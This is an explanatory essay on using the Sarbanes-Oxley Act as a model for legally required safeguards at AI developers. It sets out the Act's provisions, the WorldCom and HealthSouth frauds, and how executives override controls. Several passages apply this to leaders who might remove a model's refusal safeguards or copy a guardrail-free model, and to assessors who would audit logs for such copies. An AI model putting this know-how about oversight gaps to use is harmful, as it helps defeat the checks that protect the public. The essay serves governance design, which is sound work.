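# The Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model for legally required AI safeguards

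## What does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require, and why compare it with AI safeguards?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a 2002 United States federal law that makes the executives of public companies personally answerable for their companies' accounts and for the internal controls behind them. An internal control is a procedure that prevents or detects errors and misconduct inside an organization, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment. Congress passed the Act after a series of accounting frauds, often committed by senior managers, who were best placed to falsify accounts because they gave the bookkeepers their orders and dealt with the auditors. A company that develops advanced AI has a similar problem. Its safeguards may work against customers, outside attackers and junior staff, but its leaders are best placed to remove the safeguards, because they can order someone to switch them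 off or give themselves the access to do it.

Multi-party authorization is a software-enforced rule that a sensitive action needs approval from two or more people. Logging means keeping tamper-resistant records of who did what with a model, so that others can review them. A refusal safeguard is training or filtering that makes an AI system decline specified requests, whoever makes them. A version of the model without such safeguards is called a guardrail-free model. Companies have long used multi-party authorization and logging to protect money, but refusal safeguards have no close counterpart in finance. Accounting software may reject an entry that does not balance, but it does not check what the entry is for.

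The most explicit proposal to apply the Act to AI is *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint dated February 6, 2026. It argues that AI companies report on their own capabilities, safety tests and readiness for release with no outside check and no personal liability for misstatements, and that similar conditions produced the accounting failures behind the 2002 law. It proposes copying four parts of the Act: personal certification by executives, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. It also proposes two duties with no financial precedent, a disclosure rule for human-like features in AI products and a ban on shifting blame to AI systems by treating them as persons. The preprint is mainly about misrepresentation, and its leading evidence is harm to chatbot users. An executive who quietly removes a model's safeguards poses a different danger. That executive may never make a public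 claim that anyone could check, so the Act's internal-control requirements matter more here than its disclosure requirements.

Other writers have used the audit analogy without proposing the whole statute. Brundage and colleagues (2026) concluded that people outside the leading AI developers cannot reliably check those developers' claims about safety and security. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. It backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license private organizations to verify AI developers' work.

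### From Enron to the Act

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had kept large debts and losses out of its published accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. The board had set aside the company's code of conduct to let the chief financial officer run some of those partnerships. Staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents about the company as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, began asking questions.

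More failures followed within months, including WorldCom's. In the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Congress ordered a study of whether investment banks had helped their clients disguise their finances. The act named two of the failed companies, directing the study to examine derivatives and special-purpose vehicles at Enron and swaps of fiber-optic cable capacity at Global Crossing, a telecommunications company. The House passed its bill on April 24, 2002, and the Senate passed an amended version on July 15. Both chambers agreed on a final text ten days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30.

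Lawrence Cunningham, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware and a critic of the Act, thinks Congress moved too fast. Cunningham (2025), in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, told a House subcommittee that Congress had abandoned a decade of smaller, better-fitted reforms in a public panic and put uniform duties on companies of every size and sector. The criticism of the timetable seems fair, but the Act's content was less new. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an auditors' group, traces the duty to keep internal accounting controls to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the 2002 Act created, noted in its *Auditing Standard No. 2* that since 1993 the managers of large federally insured banks had been required to assess their controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor had to attest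 to the result. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore partly extended existing bank rules to public companies in general. The larger novelties were the personal signatures required of executives and a body to police the auditors.

### What executives must sign

Under Section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign a certification in every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, know of no untrue or misleading statement of material fact in it, and believe that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for establishing and maintaining internal controls, and state that they have evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report and have given their conclusions in it. Finally, they state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious defects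 in the controls, and about any fraud, material or not, involving management or anyone else with a significant role in those controls.

One clause requires the signers to have designed controls that bring them material information from the rest of the company. The SEC's rules call these procedures disclosure controls. They cover more than the accounts, so the signers must also hear about a pending lawsuit or the loss of a major customer. An executive who later claims that nobody told him is admitting that a system he certified did not work.

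Section 302 has no penalty of its own, but violating it counts as a violation of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which exposes the signer to SEC enforcement. In 2002, Congress raised the maximum criminal penalty for willful violations of the 1934 Act from $1 million and 10 years in prison to $5 million and 20 years.

Section 906, a separate criminal provision, requires the same two officers to attach a written statement to each periodic report that contains financial statements. The statement must certify that the report fully complies with the securities laws' reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these standards faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

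Both penalty tiers in Section 906 require proof that the officer knew the report was defective, so an executive who unknowingly signs a false report commits no crime under it. Section 906 also doesn't mention internal controls, and covers them only indirectly, because a compliant annual report must include management's assessment of them. An AI law modeled on Section 906 would punish an executive for lying about a safeguard, but would need a further provision to punish removing one.

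Executives can lose money as well as their liberty. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, Section 304 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay any bonus they received and any profit they made on the company's shares in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out. The wording does not require the misconduct to be their own.

### Management's assessment and the auditor's attestation

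Section 404 covers only internal control over financial reporting, a narrower set of controls than Section 302 covers. These controls are supposed to make the published accounts reliable. Under Section 404(a), each annual report must state that management is responsible for these controls and give management's assessment of whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. Under Section 404(b), the firm that audits the accounts must attest to that assessment as part of the audit engagement. Every public company must provide the assessment, but most are now exempt from the attestation.

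The official definition of these controls, which the SEC published with the PCAOB's first control-audit standard in *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), describes a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise, and that the board, management and staff carry out. The process should give reasonable assurance that records are accurate, that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorized, and that nobody takes or uses its assets without authority on a scale that would matter to the accounts. Because authority comes from management and the board, the definition fits a dishonest clerk better than a dishonest chief financial officer, whose approval is part of what makes a payment legitimate. A law against misuse of AI by a developer's own leaders could not use this definition unchanged, since the definition would treat an order from the chief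 executive as authorization.

Companies, investors and auditors disagreed from the start about how much Section 404(b) required auditors to do. The PCAOB received 189 comment letters on its draft standard. Many companies argued that Congress had called only for a review of management's own assessment, and that testing the controls again would duplicate work and waste money. Nearly all the investors and auditors who wrote in disagreed. The board sided with them and required auditors to test the controls directly. It reasoned that an auditor who merely reviewed management's work could not be confident enough that management's conclusion was right, and that readers of the auditor's report would assume somebody had tested the controls. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an assessor who tries to copy a model with only one approval to see whether the system blocks the attempt, rather than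 only reading the developer's policy on approvals.

Auditors originally gave two opinions, one on management's assessment and one on the controls. Under the PCAOB's later standard, they give only the opinion on the controls and must concentrate their effort where the risk is highest. The current version of the standard, *AS 2201*, warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error.

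### Protecting the people who check

Executives normally decide what their subordinates earn, and before 2002 they often had a large say in choosing the company's auditor. Several sections of the Act reduce that influence.

Section 301 transfers responsibility for the auditor to the audit committee, a committee of the board. The committee must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and settle any disagreement between the auditor and management over the accounts. Its members must be independent, so they may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must fund them at a level the committee sets. The committee must also give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. Congress enforced these requirements by barring stock exchanges from listing the shares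 of companies that don't comply.

Section 303 forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to take any action to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under it.

Section 802 makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record, intending to obstruct a federal investigation, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The offense applies to anyone, whether or not they work for a public company, and covers destruction in contemplation of an investigation that has not begun. A companion offense requires auditors to keep their working papers for five years, and a knowing and willful breach carries up to 10 years in prison. The PCAOB's standards must require auditors to keep the papers for at least seven years.

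Section 806 bars public companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing an employee for giving information about specified kinds of fraud, or about breaches of SEC rules, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the Secretary of Labor, and may go to federal court if the Secretary has not decided within 180 days. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for costs and other losses. Section 1107 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. Because Section 806 is tied closely to finance, it would not protect an engineer who reported that the chief executive had ordered a model without guardrails, unless the order also involved one of the specified frauds or a breach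 of SEC rules.

Section 406, a less famous provision, may be closer to the AI problem than any of these. It requires companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, and to disclose immediately any change to the code or waiver of it. Enron's directors had waived the company's code without plainly telling investors. A similar rule for AI would let a developer's leaders suspend a safeguard but require them to report the suspension immediately.

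### The board that inspects the auditors

Before 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. Congress replaced that arrangement with the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation. The SEC supervises it and appoints its five full-time members. Exactly two of them must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the profession can never hold a majority.

No firm may audit a public company without registering with the board. The board writes the auditing standards, which take effect only with the SEC's approval. Each year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Inspectors review the files of selected audits and examine the firm's system of quality control. The board publishes its inspection reports, but criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the defects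 to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. As enacted, the Act allowed fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $2 million for a firm, rising to $750,000 and $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent. For conduct of that kind, the board may also bar a person from the business or revoke a firm's registration, which stops it from auditing public companies.

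The board has authority only over auditors. The SEC and the courts can discipline the company whose accounts the auditors approved, and its executives.

The PCAOB's strictness also varies with its leadership. In June 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined a plan to revamp inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August the board was restructuring several offices and preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it voted to ease its quality-control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). A month later it revised its agenda for future standards after inviting public comment for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). Congress passed no new law to make these changes, and a regulator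 of AI assessors with the same design could also tighten or loosen its demands without one.

### How companies judge their controls

Section 404 requires management to state whether its controls are effective, but Congress did not define "effective." The auditing standard directs management to a recognized framework, which a body of experts must have developed with public comment. Most American companies use the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of accounting and finance associations. COSO issued its framework in 1992, and the SEC accepted it for Sarbanes-Oxley purposes, according to FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (2013). The revised edition, COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013), accounts for companies' reliance on new technologies and for rising expectations about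 fraud.

The framework divides internal control into five components:

- the control environment, meaning the organization's ethics, board oversight and lines of authority
- risk assessment
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations
- information and communication
- monitoring

Seventeen principles fall under these. *The COSO 2013 Framework* (2017), a summary by the accounting firm KPMG, lists those on the control environment. Under them, the board should demonstrate independence from management and oversee the controls, and the organization should hold individuals accountable for their part in them. These are entity-level controls, which apply across the whole organization. A rule about who approves supplier payments is a process-level control, because it covers one task.

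COSO's framework is much broader than the legal duty. It covers an organization's operations and legal compliance as well as its reporting, and COSO considers it suitable for every kind of entity. An AI developer could already use it to organize its compliance with a law on safeguards. The framework is vague because it is so broad. It would prompt the developer to consider whether its approvals were adequate, but it doesn't specify how many approvers a model without guardrails needs.

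Sarbanes-Oxley is also deliberately vague. Congress required an "adequate" control structure and left each company to choose its controls. Section 404 does not require a company to have two people approve a payment, keep a particular log or use particular software. COSO likewise accepts that a small organization can have effective controls that are less formal than a large one's. The Act does contain one strict two-person rule, but it applies to auditors. Under Section 103, a second qualified reviewer must approve every audit report before the firm issues it. A statute that required AI developers to keep multi-party authorization, logging and refusal safeguards would be more like Section 103 than Section 404 in that it would name specific controls.

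When a control fails, management and the auditor have to rate how serious the failure is on a three-step scale. The 2004 standard set out the steps as follows.

| Step | Meaning in the 2004 standard |
|---|---|
| Control deficiency | A control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time |
| Significant deficiency | There is more than a remote likelihood that a misstatement of more than trivial size will go uncaught |
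| Material weakness | There is more than a remote likelihood that a material misstatement will go uncaught |

A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Later standards use "reasonable possibility" where the 2004 standard used "more than a remote likelihood". The formal threshold barely changed, though the new phrase sounds more lenient. The 2004 standard had already explained that an event is more than remotely likely when it is reasonably possible or probable.

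The scale measures what could go wrong, whether or not anything has. Suppose a company's software lets one employee both create a supplier and pay it. If that employee handles only the office coffee budget, the company has a deficiency. If the same gap exists in the main payments system and no other control covers it, the company may have a material weakness, even if nobody has stolen anything. Management and the auditor cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Cunningham emphasizes that a company with weak controls can still have accurate accounts, and that accounts can turn out to be wrong despite strong controls. This limits what an opinion on controls can tell investors about the accounts. The limitation matters less when the public cares about the control itself, as it would with a rule against anyone copying a dangerous AI model alone.

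The 2004 standard also distinguished faults in a control's design from faults in its operation, and the second category is useful for AI. A well-designed control is deficient in operation if the person who performs it lacks the authority or qualifications to perform it effectively. An approver who cannot realistically refuse the chief executive seems to meet that description, even if the software records two approvals every time.

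### One payment, from request to published accounts

A manufacturer's sales director might ask to pay a new distributor $3 million for consulting work. Company policy requires approval from a manager in another department and, for anything above $1 million, from the chief financial officer. A purchasing clerk checks that the distributor exists, and a second clerk compares the invoice with the contract before releasing the money. These are preventive controls, which aim to stop an error or fraud before it happens. The company chose these particular controls, but the 1977 law requires it to have some such system, and Section 404 requires its managers to state whether the system works.

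An accountant records a payment as an expense, and at the end of the month a colleague compares the ledger with the bank statement. This comparison is a detective control, meant to catch what has already gone wrong. For AI, logging is also a detective control, while multi-party authorization and refusal safeguards are preventive.

At the end of the quarter, the head of the sales division tells headquarters about unusual contracts, as the company's disclosure controls require. The chief executive and chief financial officer then sign their certifications under Sections 302 and 906. The chief executive has probably never heard of this payment, but by signing he vouches for the accounts that include it and for the system that should have brought it to his attention if it mattered.

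At the end of the year, management tests the controls for its assessment under Section 404(a). Internal auditors check a sample of large payments and find that several went out without the second manager's approval. This is a deficiency, and they must work out whether it could have allowed a material misstatement in the accounts. Unless the company is exempt, the outside auditor follows a payment through the system from start to finish, tests its own sample and forms its own opinion under Section 404(b). A second reviewer at the audit firm approves the audit report. The audit committee hears about the serious deficiencies, but the annual report has to identify only those that amount to material weaknesses. The company publishes the annual report with the accounts, management's assessment, the auditor's opinion and the two officers' certifications. A year or so later, the PCAOB's inspectors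 may select this audit and ask to see the file.

Now suppose the distributor is a shell company that the chief financial officer set up. A suspicious clerk can write anonymously to the audit committee under Section 301, and Section 806 protects her if the company fires her for reporting the fraud. If the chief financial officer shows the auditor a forged contract to make the accounts misleading, he violates Section 303. If he deletes his emails to obstruct an SEC inquiry, he commits a crime under Section 802. He could go to prison under Section 906 for signing a quarterly report he knew was false. If the company has to restate its accounts, he and the chief executive may have to repay their bonuses under Section 304. All of these provisions apply after the payment. On the day of the payment, only the company's own controls could have stopped it. The chief financial officer gave one of the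 two required approvals, and a registered shell company with a matching contract and invoice could pass both clerks' checks. The only remaining safeguard was the manager in the other department, who would have had to refuse a payment that the chief financial officer wanted.

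## How do executives override controls, and what does the law do to stop them?

Management override happens when senior managers bypass controls that otherwise work, or order others to do so. In the $3 million payment example, the chief financial officer could have told the manager in the other department that the deal was urgent and confidential, or rewritten the policy so that his own approval was enough. Opponents of laws that require internal controls usually start with this problem. Executives design the controls and employ the people who operate them, so a legal duty to keep good controls may restrain everyone except the executives, who can do the most damage.

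COSO counts a departure from procedure as override only if the manager has an illegitimate purpose, such as personal gain or making the company look healthier than it is. Managers also depart from controls for good reasons, typically because something has happened that the procedure does not cover. COSO calls this "intervention" and considers it necessary, since nobody can write a procedure for every event. In practice, the main difference is that managers who intervene generally follow a policy or tell the appropriate people, while managers who override a control usually document nothing. A clerk told to skip an approval may not know which it is. A rule that makes managers record every exception is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against bad motives.

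### The case that controls cannot bind the people at the top

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) called override the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention in its guide for audit committees, *Management override of internal controls* (2005). It lightly revised the guide in 2016, and the revised text is reprinted in Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Report on the Audit Function* (2017), a Californian water utility's briefing for its directors. According to the guide, senior managers who got round seemingly sound controls committed most of the catastrophic frauds of the previous 50 years, with very few exceptions. The AICPA concluded that nobody can rely on otherwise effective controls to prevent, detect or deter false accounting by senior management. It added that Sarbanes-Oxley's reports on controls and tougher penalties may deter some fraud, but that their mere existence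 seldom gives assurance against override.

The guide presents the views of a task force, has no official standing, and cites no study for its claim about the past 50 years. Its description of how managers override controls is more useful. They invent transactions or change the dates of real ones, especially near the end of an accounting period. They build up or release reserves, which are sums set aside for expected bills, and bias the estimates behind them. They also alter the records or terms of large and unusual deals.

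The utility's briefing also reprints a 2016 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, whose members reported on frauds they had investigated. Override of controls was the main weakness in just over 20 percent of the cases, and a lack of controls was the main weakness in 29 percent. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $703,000, nearly 11 times the median for ordinary employees. The median loss also rose with the number of perpetrators, from $85,000 for one person to $633,000 for five or more. Most of the cases involved theft, and fewer than a tenth involved false accounts, so the study illustrates the effects of rank and collusion better than it measures accounting fraud.

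The accounting scholar William Kinney wrote in 2005 that better internal control is "unlikely to significantly reduce" intentional misrepresentation by managers that results from override or collusion (quoted in Donelson, Ege and McInnis, *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, 2015). When a control requires two approvals, an executive can override it by ordering a reluctant second approver to sign, or can collude with an approver who shares in the fraud, in which case the system records two valid approvals. Adding a third approver helps little if that person also reports to the same executive or joins the scheme. Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, went further in 2006, arguing that controls have little or no effect against collusion and that nearly all significant accounting frauds involve it. In 2000, before the Act, an expert panel on auditing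 had declined to recommend that auditors test controls, because it was unclear whether strong controls would reduce fraud by managers.

Several regulators disagreed. Harvey Goldschmid, an SEC commissioner when the agency was writing its rules under the Act, said that strong controls significantly deter managers from fraud. The PCAOB argued in 2004 that many frauds had depended on managers exploiting weak controls. On this view, some controls are much harder to override than others. A finance chief can order an accountant to post an entry, but cannot so easily silence an internal audit team that answers to the board. Donelson and colleagues later supported this distinction by finding that weaknesses in entity-level controls, but not in process-level ones, were associated with later discoveries of fraud. The disagreement is about how many other people an executive needs to override a control,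 and whether any of them can realistically refuse.

### WorldCom

After the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed, three new directors investigated on the board's behalf. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries from 1999 to 2002. Most of these entries concealed line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other carriers to use their networks. The company first drew down reserves to offset these costs. When the reserves ran low, it began recording the costs as assets, as if it had bought equipment, so that they no longer reduced its profit.

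Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, promised investors double-digit growth and demanded that his staff deliver it. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, directed the false entries through David Myers, the controller, who passed the instructions to Buford Yates, the director of general accounting. Two accountants under Yates, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, made sure the entries reached the ledger. According to the SEC's complaint against Vinson and Normand, senior managers reviewed the results each quarter, saw that they fell short of Wall Street analysts' expectations, and ordered entries to make up the difference. In the third quarter of 2000, the entries cut line costs by $828 million. From early 2001, Normand would also telephone the director of property accounting and tell him to add hundreds of millions of dollars to the asset records as "prepaid capacity", explaining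 that senior management had ordered it.

Sullivan could not have done this alone. The entries in the main ledger no longer matched other records, so staff in several departments had to adjust their databases and reports by hand. Many of them understood what was happening. By the second quarter of 2001 employees were sharing their worries, and by the fourth quarter some were balking at the entries and considering new jobs. When Beresford and colleagues asked why they had not gone further, employees said they feared for their jobs, in a part of Mississippi where WorldCom was among the largest and best-paying employers. Some had assumed that Sullivan, whom the industry admired, had found a legitimate way to justify the accounting. Two employees did complain to human resources about unethical accounting, but the company took no action and both left soon afterwards.

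A few people refused, including a senior employee at a subsidiary who would not reduce line costs without supporting documents. Myers responded by threatening to fly to Washington and book the entry himself. A refusal only blocks an override if the executive has no other way to carry it out. Myers also used his control over the software. In July 2001, after learning that internal auditors were reviewing line costs, he told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security to keep them out of the area that showed the head office's adjustments, and the employee did so.

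WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused requests from the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, to see the computerized ledger. Managers also gave Andersen altered revenue reports, in which they had moved questionable items to less obvious places. Andersen did not tell the audit committee that the company was obstructing the audit. Its audit method relied heavily on the company's controls, but it did not properly test whether those controls were reliable. In 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's local team that American managers had ordered them to release $33.6 million of reserves that the employees thought were already too small. Andersen's American team apparently accepted senior management's explanation.

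Internal auditors eventually exposed the scheme. Their head, Cynthia Cooper, moved up an audit of capital spending to May 2002. On May 29, a colleague who handled spending reports mentioned prepaid capacity, a term Cooper's team had apparently never heard. Myers emailed Cooper to suggest that the audit was not worth the time, and Sullivan asked her to delay it until the third quarter, but she continued. Gene Morse, a manager on her team, gained access to the journal-entry system and found the first entry quickly because the amounts were huge and round. On June 17, Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson what the entries were for. Vinson referred them to Yates, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

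Cooper had already told board member Max Bobbitt and the partner in charge at KPMG, which had replaced Andersen in mid-May. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to delay telling the audit committee, and Bobbitt refused. The committee met on June 20 and again on June 24. The company then fired Sullivan, and on June 25 it announced that it had misclassified $3.85 billion of costs. Cooper's persistence mattered a great deal, but so did her timing, because Ebbers had resigned in April and the new auditor had no past opinions to defend.

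WorldCom's controls were weak, so the case does not show executives overriding good ones. Accountants there could post entries of hundreds of millions of dollars on the basis of an email or a spoken order. Richard Thornburgh, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, told a Senate committee of a broad breakdown in internal controls, corporate governance and individual responsibility (Thornburgh (2003)). Because Sullivan never faced strong controls, the case cannot show whether Kinney was right. Myers's answer to the auditors is some evidence that such controls might have helped, since he balked at inventing the paperwork even after passing on orders for false entries for well over a year. If WorldCom had required documents for every large entry, he might have stopped cooperating sooner.

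### HealthSouth

Executives at HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, inflated earnings by about $2.7 billion. The conspiracy included every chief financial officer the company had ever had. All five of them, Aaron Beam, Michael Martin, William Owens, Weston Smith and Malcolm McVay, pleaded guilty, according to the magazine CFO. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reported that 15 former executives had pleaded guilty, while HealthSouth reported in a June 2005 filing that at least 17 former officers had agreed to do so.

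The five finance chiefs testified that the orders came from Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive. He was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records an 85-count indictment in November 2003, which prosecutors cut to 58 counts the following September. Three counts concerned the Act's certification offense. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the offense could punish an officer for innocently signing a long report that others had written, because Congress had not made clear what state of mind it required. The judge rejected the argument, but two of the three counts were later dropped. Thirty-six counts reached the jury, which acquitted him of all of them on June 28, 2005.

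Reeves reported in *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud* that many observers had thought the evidence stronger than in other fraud trials of the period. The defense did not deny the fraud but said that Scrushy had signed the filings on his subordinates' advice and knew nothing of what they had done. CorpWatch's *HealthSouth probe continues despite Scrushy acquittal* reported that the jurors believed this. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Ebbers of fraud at WorldCom, with one finance chief, Sullivan, as the main witness against him. Scrushy's jury acquitted him despite the testimony of five finance chiefs. In June 2009, a court found against Scrushy in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower.

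In this first test, certification did not remove the excuse that the chief executive did not know, although that was its purpose. The prosecution still had to prove knowledge, and the people who could testify to it were confessed criminals hoping for lighter sentences. The new penalties may have had more effect on Weston Smith, who ranked below the chief executive. According to the University of Wollongong's history of the company, he went to the authorities when he realized that the fraud was about to come out, knowing what the new law could do to him. Fear of discovery and fear of the Act both gave him reason to come forward, so we can't tell from his decision how much the Act contributed.

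HealthSouth also suggests that requiring two signatures offers little protection when the signers are not independent. The company published false accounts whether both signers knew of the fraud, as prosecutors alleged, or one deceived the other, as the jury's verdict implied.

### The ban on circumventing controls

In 1988 Congress reinforced the 1977 duty to keep accounting controls by adding a prohibition that applies to individuals, now Section 13(b)(5) of the Securities Exchange Act. The section prohibits anyone from knowingly circumventing a company's system of internal accounting controls, knowingly failing to implement such a system, or knowingly falsifying the company's books.

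The ban covers junior accountants as well as chief executives. The SEC accused Vinson and Normand of breaking it, although both were acting on orders. The SEC's *Scott D. Sullivan*, a notice of its case against the finance chief, lists separate civil actions against Myers and Yates. These cases punish fraud after the event, but in principle the ban also makes accomplices harder to find, since everyone who posts a false entry risks prosecution. It had been law for more than a decade when WorldCom's accountants followed their orders, so they evidently gave more weight to the risk of losing their jobs than to the risk of prosecution.

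Section 13(b)(5) is nevertheless the closest existing model for a law against removing AI safeguards. It makes knowingly circumventing a control an offense, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone lied to investors about it. Its weakness is that executives can often change the control first. A finance chief who changes the policy for approving payments and then follows the new version may not have circumvented anything, though the ban on false books would still apply if the payment was a sham. An executive who properly amended a policy on AI safeguards and then used the model would not have falsified anything, so the law would have to deny him the power to amend the safeguards.

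### The ban on misleading auditors

Section 303 bans coercing or misleading an auditor, and the WorldCom managers who doctored revenue reports for Andersen seem to have done what Congress meant to prohibit. When an employee asked about a discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw him out of the window if he showed the numbers to the auditors. Section 303 was enacted too late to apply to their conduct, but an older SEC rule already barred directors and officers from making false statements to a company's accountants.

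This ban, too, works by punishing people afterwards. It does help preserve evidence, because a manager who forges a document for the auditor commits a second offense and creates a document that can be used at trial. It is less useful when staff simply refuse to give the auditor access. WorldCom's staff kept Andersen out of the ledger by refusing its requests, without needing to lie, and Andersen accepted the refusal. An auditor who cannot see the records has to be willing to tell the audit committee or withhold an opinion. The AICPA's guide lists restrictions on an auditor's access to people or information among the warning signs of fraud.

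### The auditor's search for override

Under the PCAOB's standard on fraud, management remains responsible for preventing fraud, but auditors must look for override in every audit, even if they have no particular reason to suspect it. They must carry out three procedures, which correspond closely to the methods the AICPA described.

Auditors first test journal entries, the individual postings that make up the ledger. They look especially for entries made after the period closed, entries with little explanation, and entries for suspiciously round amounts. WorldCom's ledger had an unsupported entry for exactly $560 million, dated July 17, 2001, more than two weeks after the quarter ended. False journal entries are among the most common forms of override, and the finance chief and controller generally design them, according to vLex's *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*.

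Auditors also review estimates for bias, partly by comparing last year's estimates with actual results. The comparison will reveal a pattern if a company repeatedly sets aside too much and releases the surplus in bad quarters. Finally, auditors ask whether significant unusual transactions have a sensible business purpose, a question somebody should have pressed about Enron's partnerships.

These procedures don't stop an executive from giving the order, because the auditor normally arrives weeks or months later. They rely on evidence that override leaves behind, and the executive has to give a convincing explanation for it, which may mean recruiting someone to forge documents. Journal entries are the easiest of the three to test. Morse found the first suspicious entry soon after he got into the system. Estimates are harder, since an honest manager and a dishonest one can defend the same figure,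 and the AICPA concedes that the line between legitimate and illegitimate choices is not always clear.

For AI safeguards, the equivalent would be for an assessor to search the logs for copies of a model made at odd hours, without a stated reason, or under an executive's own account. The assessor would need direct access to the logs, because a developer could tamper with an extract it prepared, as WorldCom did with the reports it gave Andersen.

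### Direct reporting to the audit committee

Section 301 requires the audit committee to control the outside auditor, so that the auditor has someone to turn to when management obstructs the work. The Act does not give internal auditors the same protection, but the AICPA recommends it. Its guide says that internal auditors should answer primarily to the committee, that the committee should have the final say on dismissing or transferring senior ones, and that at every meeting it should speak with the head of internal audit without management present.

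At WorldCom, by contrast, internal audit reported in most respects to Sullivan, and until 2002 its work generally did not include financial reporting. For that reason, some employees who doubted the accounts did not tell the internal auditors. The audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year, but the company disclosed the problem within days of the committee receiving Cooper's findings.

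Direct reporting raises the number of people an executive has to win over or deceive, and unlike an extra approver, the new people don't depend on him for their pay. It is probably the most valuable measure against override that is still going on, because the audit committee can press the board to remove the executive. It cannot stop the first false entry, because nobody will have reported it yet. It also depends on directors who are willing to confront the executive. WorldCom's board authorized more than $400 million in loans and guarantees for Ebbers so that he would not have to sell his shares, and its members rarely challenged him. The AICPA says override is usually the work of "good executives gone bad", so it tells audit committees to set aside whatever they believe about their managers' honesty.

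### Hotlines

Finally, Section 301 requires every audit committee to set up a confidential channel for employees' complaints. The AICPA calls such a channel a key defense against override, and tips expose more frauds than any other method. The AICPA wants complaints about senior managers to go to the committee automatically, without management filtering them first, and internal auditors to check that this happens. It also suggests opening the channel to suppliers and customers, which the Act does not require.

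A hotline doesn't block an override by itself, but it means that an executive needs the silence of everyone who notices, as well as the help of those who take part. A written complaint also makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody warned them. A hotline might have made a real difference at WorldCom, where dozens of people had seen something wrong and those who kept quiet often said that they knew of no independent place to report it.

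HealthSouth was a harder case for a hotline because many of the people who knew most had helped falsify the accounts, so they would have been reporting their own crimes. Hotlines suit employees who notice an override before taking part in it, such as the second clerk or the manager in the other department. Executives who plan well will try to keep the number of such employees small, or limit what each one sees so that none can be sure of what is happening.

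## Do audited internal controls reduce fraud?

Regulators such as Goldschmid and skeptics such as Kinney had little data when they disagreed about whether strong controls deter fraud by managers. In late 2004, auditors began publishing opinions on the controls of the larger public companies. Researchers could then check whether companies with weak controls were the ones later found to have falsified their accounts. The results are easy to overstate because they bear on three similar-sounding claims.

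The most modest claim is that weak controls predict fraud. To support it, a researcher must show that frauds come to light more often at companies with reported weaknesses than at similar companies without them. The auditor must also have reported the weakness before anyone knew of the fraud, since an auditor who learns of a fraud will normally report a weakness.

A stronger claim is that weak controls enable fraud, meaning that the same executives would have committed less of it under better controls. To establish this, researchers must not only show that weak controls predict fraud but also rule out common causes of both. For example, a company in financial trouble may cut its accounting staff and also inflate its sales, even if the staff it cut would never have noticed the inflated sales.

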